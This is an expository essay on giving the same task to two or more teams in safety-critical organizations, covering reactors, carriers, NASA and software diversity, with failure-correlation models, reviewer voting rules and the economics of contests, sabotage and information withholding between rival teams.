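# Redundant Assignment and Internal Competition in Safety-Critical Organizations

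## What it means to give two teams the same task

Redundant assignment is the practice of giving the same task to two or more teams on purpose. A space agency orders two different capsules so that its astronauts can still fly if one has a fault. A software company lets two groups build the same product and ships whichever turns out better. Managers do this for insurance, since one team may catch the other's failure or make up for it, and for rivalry, which may make both teams work harder. Many want both from the same pair of teams, which is hard because a team that wants to win has a reason to keep quiet about a dangerous flaw it finds, even though telling the other team would help everyone.

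The choice matters most in safety-critical organizations, such as nuclear power stations, whose failures are rare and severe and partly harm outsiders. A restaurant can usually learn by trial and error, because it finds out within days that a dish is bad and can drop it. A reactor operator can't risk a meltdown to find the weak points in its procedures, and a long period without accidents is weak evidence that it is safe, because an unsafe operator can also go ten years without one by luck. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1988 that trial and error is the best way to manage risk. Researchers at Berkeley who studied safety-critical organizations disagreed, arguing that a single error could end some industries. Organizations in those industries have to find their mistakes before they do harm, and giving someone else the same task is one way to try.

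Companies that develop advanced AI also have to choose whether to give two teams the same task, both in capabilities work (making AI systems able to do more) and in safety work (making them reliable, controllable and harmless). Most of the evidence, though, comes from ships, reactors, spacecraft, laboratory experiments and government offices.

### Four arrangements

The word "redundancy" covers at least four arrangements that have little in common beyond the number of parties.

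When one team backs up another, the task succeeds if either team succeeds. For example, a traveller with an early flight might ask two friends to call at four in the morning. One call is enough, and the traveller doesn't have to choose between them. If neither friend calls, each is responsible for missing their own call, but the traveller is responsible for the plan. This is particularly true if both friends were going to the same party the night before, which could make them both oversleep.

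A contest ends with a choice and a prize. For example, a couple orders sample cakes from two bakers, tastes both, and hires one to make their wedding cake. The couple is the referee, the party that compares the results and decides between them. The contest works only if they pick a good cake, which depends on their taste as well as the bakers' skill. Afterwards, the winner is responsible for the cake and the couple for the choice. Most of the trouble with contests starts with the loser, who is responsible for nothing and gets no prize.

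A pharmacist who reads a doctor's prescription before filling it carries out a second check, in which one party does the work and another examines it. There is only one piece of work, and the pharmacist decides whether to pass it. The pharmacist can err by approving an unsafe prescription (false approval) or rejecting a safe one (false rejection). The doctor is responsible for what the prescription says and the pharmacist for approving it, but each might rely on the other to catch mistakes.

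Unowned overlap occurs when two parties share a task but have no rule about who decides or who answers for it if the task isn't done. Two flatmates who both buy milk without such a rule will have two cartons some weeks and none in others. Nobody would choose this arrangement, but it tends to appear when a manager assigns a job to two teams and puts off saying how the overlap will be resolved.

One arrangement can easily turn into another. If managers promise a bonus to whichever backup team finishes first, the backup becomes a contest. If they forget to name a referee, the contest becomes unowned overlap. The rule for success also has to suit the task. Having two teams each try to build a working valve is a sensible backup, but giving each team the power to declare the valve safe is not, because one mistaken approval is then enough to let a bad valve through.

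### Waste or insurance

For much of the twentieth century, the people who reorganized governments treated duplication simply as waste. The US Congress created the Hoover Commission in 1947 to overhaul the executive branch. *An Appraisal of the Hoover Commission Approach To Administrative Reorganization* quotes the statute, which set a policy of "eliminating duplication and overlapping of services, activities, and functions". Ten years earlier, Franklin Roosevelt had sent Congress a similar complaint from a committee of his own, that the government had over 100 separate departments, boards and agencies, and that neither the president nor Congress could supervise them or keep them from contradicting each other.

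Roosevelt himself created much of the overlap among the New Deal agencies. In the second volume of *The Age of Roosevelt*, the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. described a president who let the agencies' jurisdictions overlap with one another and with those of the cabinet departments, and who liked the result. Subordinates with claims on the same job could fight over it while he watched, and the big decisions came back to him. Schlesinger admitted that this was sloppy and caused much trouble, but thought it guarded against stagnation. Roosevelt was in effect running contests with himself as referee. With more than 100 agencies to watch, he can hardly have refereed every contest, and where he did not, no one was responsible for the overlap.

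The best-known defence of duplication came from the political scientist Martin Landau, in "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap" (1969). Landau began with an emergency landing he had experienced as a passenger. The rudder had malfunctioned, and the pilot explained afterwards that he had compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that a commercial airliner "is a very redundant system" and is reliable for that reason. He thought public agencies could gain reliability in the same way.

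The engineering behind the analogy was fairly new. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who was trying to build a working computer out of thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. In 1956 he proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority answer. The system could then be more reliable than any of its parts, and engineers could calculate by how much.

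Landau also made an argument that does not rely on rudders and may suit organizations better. An agency that puts a plan into effect is running an experiment, and without a control it cannot tell whether another plan would have done better. An agency that does not know the best course should therefore run several competing strategies at once, independently of each other. If it keeps only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", nobody in it can detect an error. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), a blog post on American defence procurement, applies the passage to the F-35 fighter, arguing that once officials commit for decades to a single programme, they have no alternative to compare its results with.

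An organization can give two teams the same task so that one backs up the other, which helps only if whatever makes one team fail leaves the other unaffected. It can also do so to compare their plans, but this is useful only if someone makes the comparison and is then willing to drop the worse plan.

Jonathan Bendor applied Landau's defence to real agencies, first in case studies of city transport and then in his book *Parallel Systems* (1985). In the case studies, *Redundancy in Public Transit* (1980), he expected overlapping services to be more reliable and competing planners to search harder for alternatives. His expectation about reliability held in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the bus agency had two long strikes and the rapid-rail district had mechanical trouble and labour disputes. Because the two organizations were almost completely independent, a failure in one did not impair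 the other, and together they were more reliable than either alone. The 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake tested the same overlap more severely by closing the Bay Bridge. According to ACCESS Magazine's *Redundancy the Lesson from the Loma Prieta Earthquake*, many commuters still got to work on time because of the other bridges and a rail tube under the bay with "huge and underused capacity".

In Washington, D.C., one authority ran both buses and trains, so by Landau's reasoning the service should have been fragile. It did better than Bendor expected, largely because of a conservative technical design, although managers gave the ageing bus system too little attention. Cautious engineering apparently provided some of the reliability that a second agency would have added. But a handful of cities with different trains and different unions cannot settle much, and a bus strike differs from a safety failure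 because it does little lasting harm and gives everyone practice in coping. Bendor's Bay Area result supports backup between organizations that barely interact, but it is much weaker evidence about two teams on the same corridor who want the same promotion.

### The carrier and the reactor

In the 1980s the argument moved to dangerous machinery. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow identified two properties of risky systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes both. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part reaches the others before anyone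 can step in. Perrow held that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident that nobody could have foreseen, and that extra safety devices do not prevent this, because each device is one more part. For example, in 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

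The Berkeley group looked for organizations that would be expected to fail but did not. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) reported on their time aboard American aircraft carriers, where crews of mostly inexperienced young people land jets on a moving deck. They distinguished duplication, where two units perform the same function, from overlap, where two units share some functions, and found plenty of both.

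A good example is an aircraft carrier's arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing plane. Crews must set each of four engines for the plane's weight and speed. Too heavy a setting can pull out the tailhook, and too light a setting can let the plane roll off the end of the deck. Separate teams set the engines by hand in separate compartments, two other stations repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening in. By April 1987 the USS *Enterprise* had completed 250,000 of these landings, which required about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members guessed that there had been six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in twenty years.

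Nearly all the redundancy in the carrier studies consists of second checks. The backups on board were mostly people with other jobs, because a ship has no room for a spare department. Units ran below capacity so that they could absorb a neighbouring unit's work, and officers had learned several posts besides their own. Carriers do not have two crews compete to run the flight deck and reward the better one. The studies are therefore good evidence for checking and cross-training, but almost no evidence about contests between teams.

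They also covered only part of the ship. A chapter in *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original research looked at subunits that may not represent the whole organization. The *Enterprise* had recently run aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, and Rochlin and colleagues suspected that an overloaded exercise was partly to blame.

Dulac and colleagues go further and argue that aircraft carriers are not a counterexample to Perrow's theory at all. In peacetime a carrier can delay or divert its aircraft, so the coupling is loose, and its crew understand almost all the technical aspects of their work, so the complexity is low. They contrast this with the Space Shuttle, whose fuel tank shed foam for two decades without anyone fully understanding why. They also criticize Perrow for writing as if redundancy were the only safety measure engineers had, when designers can also remove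 the hazard or simplify the system.

An arresting engine has a correct setting, so a listener who knows it can catch a wrong one. A second team of engineers studying the foam has no known answer to check against. It can help only by thinking differently from the first team, and someone must then judge between them. This difference probably explains more of the disagreement between the two camps than either camp's general theory does.

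Another case from aviation counters Landau's airliner example. In June 1982 a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. The engines restarted at a lower altitude, and the crew landed in Jakarta. Downer writes that the industry had thought such a failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat the signs of it as an instrument fault. When one cause makes supposedly independent parts, or teams, fail together, engineers call it a common-mode failure. Downer also points out that duplicate parts need a mechanism that notices a failure and switches between them. Duplicating that mechanism only creates the need for another above it. The chain therefore ends in a single part that has to work, which in an organization with two rival teams is the referee.

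Human backups also have weaknesses. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who largely sided with Perrow in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), listed several ways redundancy backfires, including that a good backup hides the failures it makes up for. *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration* (Bakx, 2010) describes a related problem among the two-pilot crews of Apache attack helicopters. Shared training lets one pilot take over from the other but makes it harder for either to bring a fresh view.

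### Three harms

Unlike a hydraulic pump and its spare, two teams given the same task know about each other. They may act on that knowledge in ways that leave the organization worse off than if it had given the task to only one team.

Information hoarding is withholding knowledge that would help a rival team or the organization as a whole. For example, a team might discover that a shared test rig gives false readings, correct its own figures and tell no one else. Sabotage is effort spent on lowering a rival's result instead of raising one's own. It includes unfairly harsh reviews as well as tampering with equipment. Both are most tempting in a contest, where one team gains when the other loses.

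Rochlin and colleagues rarely saw either on the carriers. Their explanation was that officers of the same rank compete for ratings, but each gains when the whole ship performs well and suffers when it does not. If that is right, how an organization pays and promotes people matters more than whether it duplicates their work. The observation has limits, since the researchers were guests of the Navy and relied partly on officers' accounts. The same article describes the Navy as "visibly reluctant" to admit that a ship is not ready until its problems are severe, which is also a way of withholding bad news, though from superiors rather than rivals.

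Lost accountability is the oldest of the three complaints. When two parties hold the same task, each may do less because it expects the other to act or to take the blame, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In the 1930s the President's Committee on Administrative Management made this complaint about boards, which it said "diffuse responsibility", cause delay and breed cliques. A few years later the political scientist Herman Finer argued that democratic government depends on clear lines of command. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* treats his position as the conventional one ever since. Neither the committee nor Finer was writing about rival teams, and the complaint may not apply at all to a contest with a named referee. It best fits overlap that nobody owns, and second checks in which the worker and the checker each rely on the other. But if Landau was right, removing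 the second party makes it clear who is responsible while leaving nobody in a position to notice that person's mistakes.

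## How much a second team reduces the risk of failure

In the simplest calculation, which assumes that teams fail independently, a second team greatly reduces the risk of failure. If each team fails at a task 5% of the time, both fail in 5% of 5% of cases, or 0.25%. With a third team, all three fail in one case in 8,000. Downer gives the engineers' version, in which two parts that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing have a 1 in 100 million chance of failing together.

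Engineers like to multiply the failure probabilities of the two teams' systems partly because testing is so slow. To be 99% confident that a reactor's safety system will miss no more than one emergency in 1,000, testers have to see it work about 4,600 times without a failure (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*). For one in 10,000, they need 46,000 successes. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, which nobody can show by testing before the aircraft enters service. Multiplication can quickly produce a figure that low, but the figure is valid only if the failures are independent, and keeping the teams apart isn't enough to ensure that.

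### Cases that are hard for everyone

In the early 1980s, some engineers had separate teams write the same program and then ran all the versions side by side. They tended to assume that the programs would fail independently if the programmers never talked to each other. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA's Langley Research Center explained why this does not follow. They start from the cases that a team might face, where a case is one set of inputs for a program, or might be one design for a review team.

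Let θ(x) be the chance that a team fails on case x, if the organization picks the team at random from all those it might have hired. For any one case, two separate teams do fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(x) squared. But nobody knows in advance which case will come up, so the overall risk is an average over all of them:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over cases and Var is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty differs from case to case. The first term is the result of simple multiplication. The second is zero if every case is equally hard and positive otherwise, so on average separate teams fail together at least as often as multiplication predicts, and usually more often.

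For example, suppose that one case in ten is hard, and that each team has a 50% chance of failing on a hard case and never fails on the others. Each team then fails on 5% of all cases. Both fail on a quarter of the hard cases, or 2.5% of all cases, which is ten times the 0.25% obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates. The second team halves the risk instead of dividing it by twenty. The organization would need six teams to get below 0.25%.

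Similarly, if a student gets an exam question wrong, the question was probably hard, so a student taking the same exam in another room probably had trouble with it too. In the example above, if one team fails, the case must be hard, so the other team's chance of failing on it is 50% rather than 5%.

The next table shows how much depends on the spread of difficulty. The single team is equally good in every row.

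| How difficulty is spread | One team fails | Two teams both fail | Three teams all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case defeats a team 5% of the time | 5% | 0.25% | 0.0125% |
| One case in ten defeats a team half the time | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| One case in twenty defeats every team | 5% | 5% | 5% |

An organization that knows only that its teams fail 5% of the time cannot tell which row of the table it is in. A low failure rate does not show that the teams fail independently, since, as Eckhardt and Lee point out, independence depends on how much the difficulty varies and not on its average level. Mature safety-critical organizations are probably nearer the bottom of the table than the top. They have had decades to deal with the ordinary cases, and their remaining failures are mostly strange ones that nearly any team would miss, like volcanic ash in all four engines.

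The formula counts a case as a success if either team gets it right. That fits a reactor with two protection computers, each of which can shut it down on its own, but not two groups of engineers who submit conflicting reports, because a referee then has to choose between them. In the example, the teams disagree on 5% of all cases. A referee who guesses will be wrong on half of those, which adds 2.5 percentage points to the 2.5% where both teams fail. The total failure rate is then 5%, the same as for one team alone. A referee who is right four times in five reduces it to 3.5%. Even with a poor referee, disagreement is a useful warning that the case is hard, provided someone has time to investigate.

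Voting removes the need for a wise referee but requires more teams. Eckhardt and Lee considered a population of programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 runs, with a spread of difficulty that they thought realistic. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion runs. With the spread included, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs. Voting can also make things worse on a case that most teams get wrong. If 60% of teams would fail on a case, a single team fails 60% of the time, a majority vote among three fails 65% of the time, and a majority vote among five fails 68% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee thought such cases were probably very unlikely in software, but they seem more plausible in a profession whose members all learned from the same textbook.

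These calculations also assume that hiring a second team does not change how hard the first one works. It may, and *Redundancy and Reliability*, a paper on systems that depend on people, shows that free-riding can make a system with more redundancy less reliable. If the teams are fully independent, slacking would have to raise each team's failure rate from 5% to 22% before the pair was no better than one diligent team. In the example with shared hard cases, a rise to 7% would cancel the benefit of the second team.

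Nobody can measure θ for a new project, since that would mean hiring dozens of teams and watching them all attempt the same cases. The model also describes averages, and a particular pair of teams may do much better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that an organization with two programs that each fail once in 1,000 times can't claim that the pair fails once in a million, and has to test the pair instead.

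They also describe how a second program can improve the failure rate a developer can promise by more than it improves the average. For example, a development process might usually produce good programs but occasionally produce a terrible one. Adding a second program might only halve the average failure rate, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, because the good programs all share a few flaws. But the rate that the developer can promise with 99% confidence might improve tenfold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, because two terrible programs are unlikely to be terrible in the same places. These numbers are hypothetical, but an organization that will build only one reactor should care more about the rate it can promise than about the average.

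### Making the second team work differently

If two teams fail together because they find the same things hard, an obvious remedy is to make them work differently. A manager might require different programming languages, or have one team test with simulations and the other with physical models. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to cover this by giving each method its own measure of difficulty, θ_A for method A and θ_B for method B:

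P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, replaces the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. It is positive if the cases that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. If each case is as hard for one method as for the other, the covariance equals the variance and the two formulas are the same.

If, in the earlier example, only half of team A's hard cases are also hard for team B, and both teams have the same number of hard cases in total, each team still fails 5% of the time, but they fail together on 1.25% of cases instead of 2.5%. If their hard cases overlap only by chance, joint failure falls to 0.25%, the rate for independent teams, and if they don't overlap at all, it falls to zero.

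Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Littlewood and Miller found one in the data from one experiment, but in rather contrived conditions, and they found a positive covariance in data from the better-known Knight–Leveson experiment. It is safer to conclude that two methods always differ a little, so a pair of teams using different methods should do better on average than an equally good pair using the same one. Littlewood and Miller also proved that, other things being equal, an organization with more backup teams than methods should spread the methods as evenly as it can. With five teams and three methods, it is better to split them two, two and one than three, one and one. There is no equally simple rule for majority votes, and using different methods can even make a two-out-of-three vote less reliable.

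The assumption that the two methods are equally good is a big one, because there is often a good reason to prefer the first. Suppose that team B uses an unfamiliar method and fails on 60% of the cases that are hard for team A. The pair then fails on 3% of all cases, which is worse than the 2.5% for two teams using the familiar method, no matter how much B's other mistakes differ from A's.

Keeping teams apart can also make mistakes in the requirements harder to catch. Airbus used different versions of its flight-control software on the A320. Boeing decided against doing so on the 777 because it would have had to restrict conversations between its software and system engineers, and those conversations catch such mistakes. This was a reasonable worry, since a mistake in the requirements affects every team that works from them. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*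 examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. Two teams that use the same tests will tend to remove the same flaws and miss the same ones.

The extreme case is a backup identical to the original. In 1996 the guidance computer on the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down when it received a number too big for its software to handle. The backup ran the same software and, Downer writes, shut down a few milliseconds later, after which the rocket broke up.

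A manager could instead spend the second team's budget on the first team. This often works well early on and badly later, because people find and fix the most frequent faults first. In a large set of problem reports from IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only once in 5,000 years of use. Removing one such fault makes almost no difference. A second team can protect against many of them without anyone having to find them, but Littlewood and colleagues say too little data has been published to tell which approach is cheaper in real projects.

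### Who has to say yes

An organization that uses second checks has to count false approvals and false rejections separately, because a rule that reduces one can increase the other. If either of two computers can shut down a reactor, they will miss fewer emergencies than one computer would, but they will also cause more needless shutdowns. Landau's defence of redundancy was mostly about the chance that an agency fails to do something. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended it to cover both kinds of error and used it to study NASA before and after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

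Suppose each reviewer passes 10% of unsafe systems and blocks 20% of safe ones, and reviewers err independently. Their joint error rates depend on the rule for combining their verdicts.

| Rule | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 20% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 1% | 36% |
| Two reviewers, either can approve | 19% | 4% |
| Three reviewers, two must approve | 2.8% | 10.4% |

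In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz derived the general formulas for the two-reviewer rules. If each reviewer would approve a project with probability p, it gets through with probability p² when both must approve and p(2 − p) when either can. The first probability is lower unless p is zero or one, so requiring both approvals stops more bad projects and also more good ones.

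Adding a second reviewer can make a system ten times as safe if both must approve it, or nearly twice as dangerous if one approval is enough. When a manager says that two teams looked at a system, we learn little unless we also know what would have happened if one of them had objected. An organization can also require both approvals on paper but accept one in practice, for example if a project leader who is refused by one safety team can ask another.

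The best rule depends on how common unsafe systems are and how bad each mistake is. Suppose that 10 of every 100 systems are unsafe. A single reviewer approves one of those and blocks 18 of the 90 safe ones. Requiring a second approval prevents 0.9 unsafe approvals and blocks another 14.4 safe systems. The second approval is worthwhile if approving an unsafe system is more than 16 times as bad as blocking a safe one. That is obviously true for a reactor or a crewed rocket, particularly since engineers can usually rework a blocked system, but probably not for a word processor.

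In the fourth row, requiring two votes out of three gives fewer errors of both kinds than one reviewer does, but the organization has to pay two more salaries. *Committees Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), also by Sah and Stiglitz, notes that if the committee stays the same size, requiring more votes for approval lets fewer bad projects through but blocks more good ones.

All these figures assume that reviewers err independently, which Eckhardt and Lee's argument makes doubtful. Suppose that one unsafe system in five is so convincing that half of all reviewers pass it, and that reviewers always catch the other four. Each reviewer still passes 10% of unsafe systems, but two reviewers who must both approve now pass 5% of them, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent. Adding the second reviewer therefore prevents only a little over half as many unsafe approvals as it would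 under independence. If the reviewers' needless objections remain independent, they still block 36% of safe systems.

Needless delays are also easier to see than the benefit of review. A needless delay annoys everyone on the day it happens, while an unsafe shuttle may fly many times before anything goes wrong. So managers are likely to feel that their reviewers are too strict even when the reviewers are too lax. NASA's history fits this to some extent. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, which the National Academies quote, found that NASA had an "extensive and redundant safety program" during and after the Moon landings. The programme had lost at least some of its effectiveness by 1986, when the agency was under great pressure to fly more often. Complacency and budget cuts may explain the decline just as well as a dislike of delay.

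### The best of several attempts

In a contest, the organization wants one very good result, so it matters how much better the best attempt is than a typical one. Suppose each attempt's quality is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. One attempt has an average quality of 1/2. The better of two averages 2/3, the best of three 3/4, and the best of n attempts n/(n + 1). The second team therefore adds 1/6, the third adds 1/12, and the fourth adds only 1/20.

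As with backups, the gain disappears if the attempts are alike. In the 1950s the US Air Force and the US Army each built a medium-range missile, Thor and Jupiter, which one general called "about as alike as the Ford and the Chevrolet". *Unpacking the Various Meanings of Redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) uses the pair as an example of waste and attributes that waste to each service's wish to expand. It contrasts the pair with the bombers, submarines and land-based missiles that carry American nuclear weapons. Each of these three was meant to be able to inflict massive damage on the Soviet Union by itself, but they work in very different ways.

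The gain also depends on whether the referee can recognize quality, which matters more for safety than the number of teams. A contest can improve a rocket's speed or cost without reducing its risk of exploding. If each design has a 5% chance of a dangerous flaw that the referee can't see, the winning design also has a 5% chance, whether two teams compete or twenty.

An organization can make a contest less expensive by learning from early results and stopping the weaker teams, instead of funding every team to the end. The economist Richard Nelson studied this approach for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he argued for developing several designs at once when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

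Suppose that developing an engine costs $100 million and that the first $10 million of work shows how good the design is. An agency could start four designs for $40 million and finish the best for another $90 million. It would spend $130 million instead of $100 million and raise the expected quality from 1/2 to 4/5 on the scale above. If the early work showed nothing about the designs' quality, the agency would have to guess which one to finish or spend $400 million to finish all four.

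Scherer (2011) returned to Nelson's argument in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* and found that it pays to support more approaches when success is worth more and when each approach is less likely to succeed. If each independent approach has an even chance of success, four give a better than 90% chance that at least one works. If each has a one in five chance, it takes eleven. An organization with time to spare can try some approaches together and the rest later, and Scherer found such mixtures somewhat more profitable.

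Nelson's method helps an agency choose the best design, but stopping work on the three weaker engines also leaves it without a backup. If the winning engine turns out two years later to have a dangerous flaw, the teams that could have built a replacement will be working on something else. An agency that wants insurance as well as the best design has to keep funding at least one of the losing teams.

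### Estimating what nobody found

Two teams that look for flaws in the same system can compare their findings to estimate how many flaws both have missed, which a single team cannot do. The method, capture–recapture, comes from the study of wild animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, tags them and puts them back. If half of the fish in a second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake.

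Suppose that one team finds 12 flaws in a design, another finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12 flaws, so it seems to find about half of what is there. Since it found 10, there should be about 20 in total:

estimated total = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about 4 of the estimated 20 remain. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the teams had found 5 flaws in common instead of 6, the estimated total would have been 24, and with 7 it would have been 17.

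More seriously, the calculation works only if every flaw is equally easy to find, or if the two teams at least find different ones easy. If some flaws are obvious to everyone, both teams will find them, so the overlap will be large, each team will look more thorough than it is, and the estimate will be too low. Suppose the design has 40 flaws, and neither team knows how to look for 20 of them. The teams could still find 12 and 10 of the other 20, with 6 in common, which would give an estimate of 20 flaws in total. They would report that about 4 flaws remained when there were 24. Eckhardt and Lee's variance causes this error too, and it does more harm here because the low estimate leads the organization to believe it is nearly finished.

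The estimate will instead be too high if one team looks mainly at the software and the other mainly at the hardware, because they will find few of the same flaws. This is the safer mistake, since it leads people to keep looking. The organization also has to choose what it wants from a second team, because teams that look in different places find more flaws but the overlap between their lists is a less reliable guide to how many are left.

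The estimate also depends on both teams handing in complete lists. Suppose the second team has seen the first team's list and withholds the 4 flaws that only the second team found, perhaps to use them later. It reports only the 6 flaws that both teams found. The estimated total falls to (12 × 6) / 6 = 12, and the organization concludes that it has found every flaw.

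## What rivalry does to effort, sharing and sabotage in theory

The calculations so far mostly treat each team's failure rate as fixed. But a team that gains by beating another might work harder, withhold what it finds, as the team in the last example did, or obstruct its rival. Economists have modelled these choices since the early 1980s, mostly to study employees competing for promotion.

### A prize for the better team

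The basic model of a contest comes from Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981). They wanted to explain, among other things, why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills have not tripled. They explain the president's salary as a prize that makes everyone below try harder. In the model, two contestants each choose how much effort to make, luck raises or lowers their results, and the one with the better result gets the larger of two fixed prizes, regardless of the margin.

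One more unit of effort is worth ΔW × g(0) to a contestant, where ΔW is the gap between the prizes and g(0) is the amount by which a one-unit lead raises the chance of winning when the contestants are otherwise level. Each contestant keeps adding effort until the next unit would cost more than that. Suppose the winning team gets $400,000 more than the losing team, and a one-unit lead raises the chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points, so an extra unit of effort is worth $10,000. If e units of effort cost a team e²/2 thousand dollars, one more unit costs about e thousand dollars, so each team stops at 10 units, which cost it $50,000. Each team would put in twice as much effort if the prize gap doubled, and half as much if the role of luck doubled, because a one-unit lead would then raise the chance of winning by only half as much.

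Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, allowed the contestants to damage each other's work. In a simple version, team i's output is its own effort, minus the sabotage of its rival j, plus luck:

output of team i = e_i − s_j + luck

Only the difference between the two outputs decides the winner, so taking one unit away from the rival is worth exactly as much as adding one unit to one's own work. The prize rewards both at the same rate, ΔW × g(0). If s units of sabotage cost k·s²/2 thousand dollars, each team chooses

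e = ΔW × g(0)

s = e / k

net output = e − s = e(1 − 1/k)

Here k is the cost of damaging the rival's work relative to the cost of improving one's own. The middle columns of the table keep the $400,000 prize gap, so e = 10. The last column shows the effort the organization should aim for, 10(k − 1)/(k + 1), if each unit of output is worth $10,000 and the organization has to cover its teams' costs.

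| k | Each team's sabotage | Each team's net output | Best effort to aim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage impossible | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The sabotage does neither team any good, since each still wins half the time. When k is 2, each team spends $25,000 on sabotage as well as $50,000 on effort, and the organization gets output worth $50,000 for work that cost $75,000. The $400,000 gap would have been right if sabotage were impossible, but here it is three times too large. Lazear's main conclusion was similarly that some narrowing of pay differences is efficient among people whom a firm ranks against each other. A smaller gap helps because it removes the last units of effort and sabotage, which are the most expensive, although the teams still do one unit of sabotage for every k units of effort.

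Lazear and Rosen assumed that the contestants are identical, do not collude and do not know whom they will face when they choose their effort. None of these assumptions fits two teams that work down the corridor from each other. The teams could agree to work less hard, since each would still win half the time and would save $50,000. One team is also likely to be better than the other. If it is much better, a little more effort or sabotage hardly changes the odds, so both teams should do less of each. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economic research, describes a study of British horse racing that fits this prediction. Jockeys were more likely to bump or block other horses in races where the better horses carried extra weight to even the field. A manager who helps the weaker team to keep a contest close may get more sabotage along with more effort.

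An organization that can measure each team's output could pay for that output instead of holding a contest. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* shows that this is better when workers dislike risk, unless a large enough shock hits everyone's output at once. If two teams both produce little in a year, they may have been lazy or the problem may have been hard, and comparing them helps to tell which did better on the same problem. Eckhardt and Lee's hard cases are such a shared shock. This is a problem for an organization that also wants a backup, because the more difficulties the teams share, the fairer the comparison but the less each team protects against the other's failure.

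### Keeping quiet

Chowdhury and Gürtler count the effort sabotage takes, the cost of hiding it and the likely punishment as parts of its cost, k. Tampering with a rival's equipment takes time, and someone might notice. Withholding information is sabotage with a very low k, because it takes almost no effort and is easy to hide and hard to punish. Writing up a finding for another team might take an afternoon, while staying silent takes no time and leaves no act to discover. If someone later asks about the finding, the team can say it was still checking.

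Chowdhury and Gürtler give the example of Microsoft after 2000, where managers rated employees against each other and those at the bottom often had reason to fear for their jobs. Some employees reportedly withheld information from colleagues to stop them from getting ahead. This evidence is anecdotal, but the survey also cites a study of Australian employees, who tended to help each other less if their pay depended on relative performance.

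The formula for sabotage overstates the harm of withholding information in one respect, because silence can't hurt the rival by more than the information would have helped. Suppose a team discovers false readings on a shared test rig, and the news would be worth 3 units of output to its rival. Sharing it would lower the team's chance of winning by 7.5 percentage points, an expected loss of $30,000 with the prize above. Unless conscience, a reward or the fear of discovery outweighs that loss, the team keeps quiet, and the rival does the same with its own discoveries, even if neither wishes the other harm. If the false readings hide a flaw that could destroy a rocket, the organization may lose far more than $30,000, but that loss affects the team's decision only if the team bears some of it.

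### Sharing the reward

An organization could instead reward the two teams together, so that neither gains from the other's trouble. But joint rewards encourage free riding, which Holmstrom (1982) analysed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* for groups whose members share what they jointly produce. If two teams split the value of their output equally, each gets $5,000 of the $10,000 its next unit is worth, and stops at 5 units of effort instead of 10. With five teams, each would stop at 2 units.

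Holmstrom's solution needs an outsider, such as an owner, who can pay the group less than it has produced. For example, the owner might promise each of two teams $100,000 if together they produce 20 units, and nothing if they fall short. Each team then loses the whole sum if it slacks, so both are willing to supply 10 units. Partners who always divide everything among themselves cannot make this threat. The solution can fail if each team expects the other to do nothing, because neither then has a reason to start. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that it can also fail when members dislike risk. It could also be dangerous in a safety-critical organization, because if one accident costs everyone their bonus, everyone has a reason to cover up a small one.

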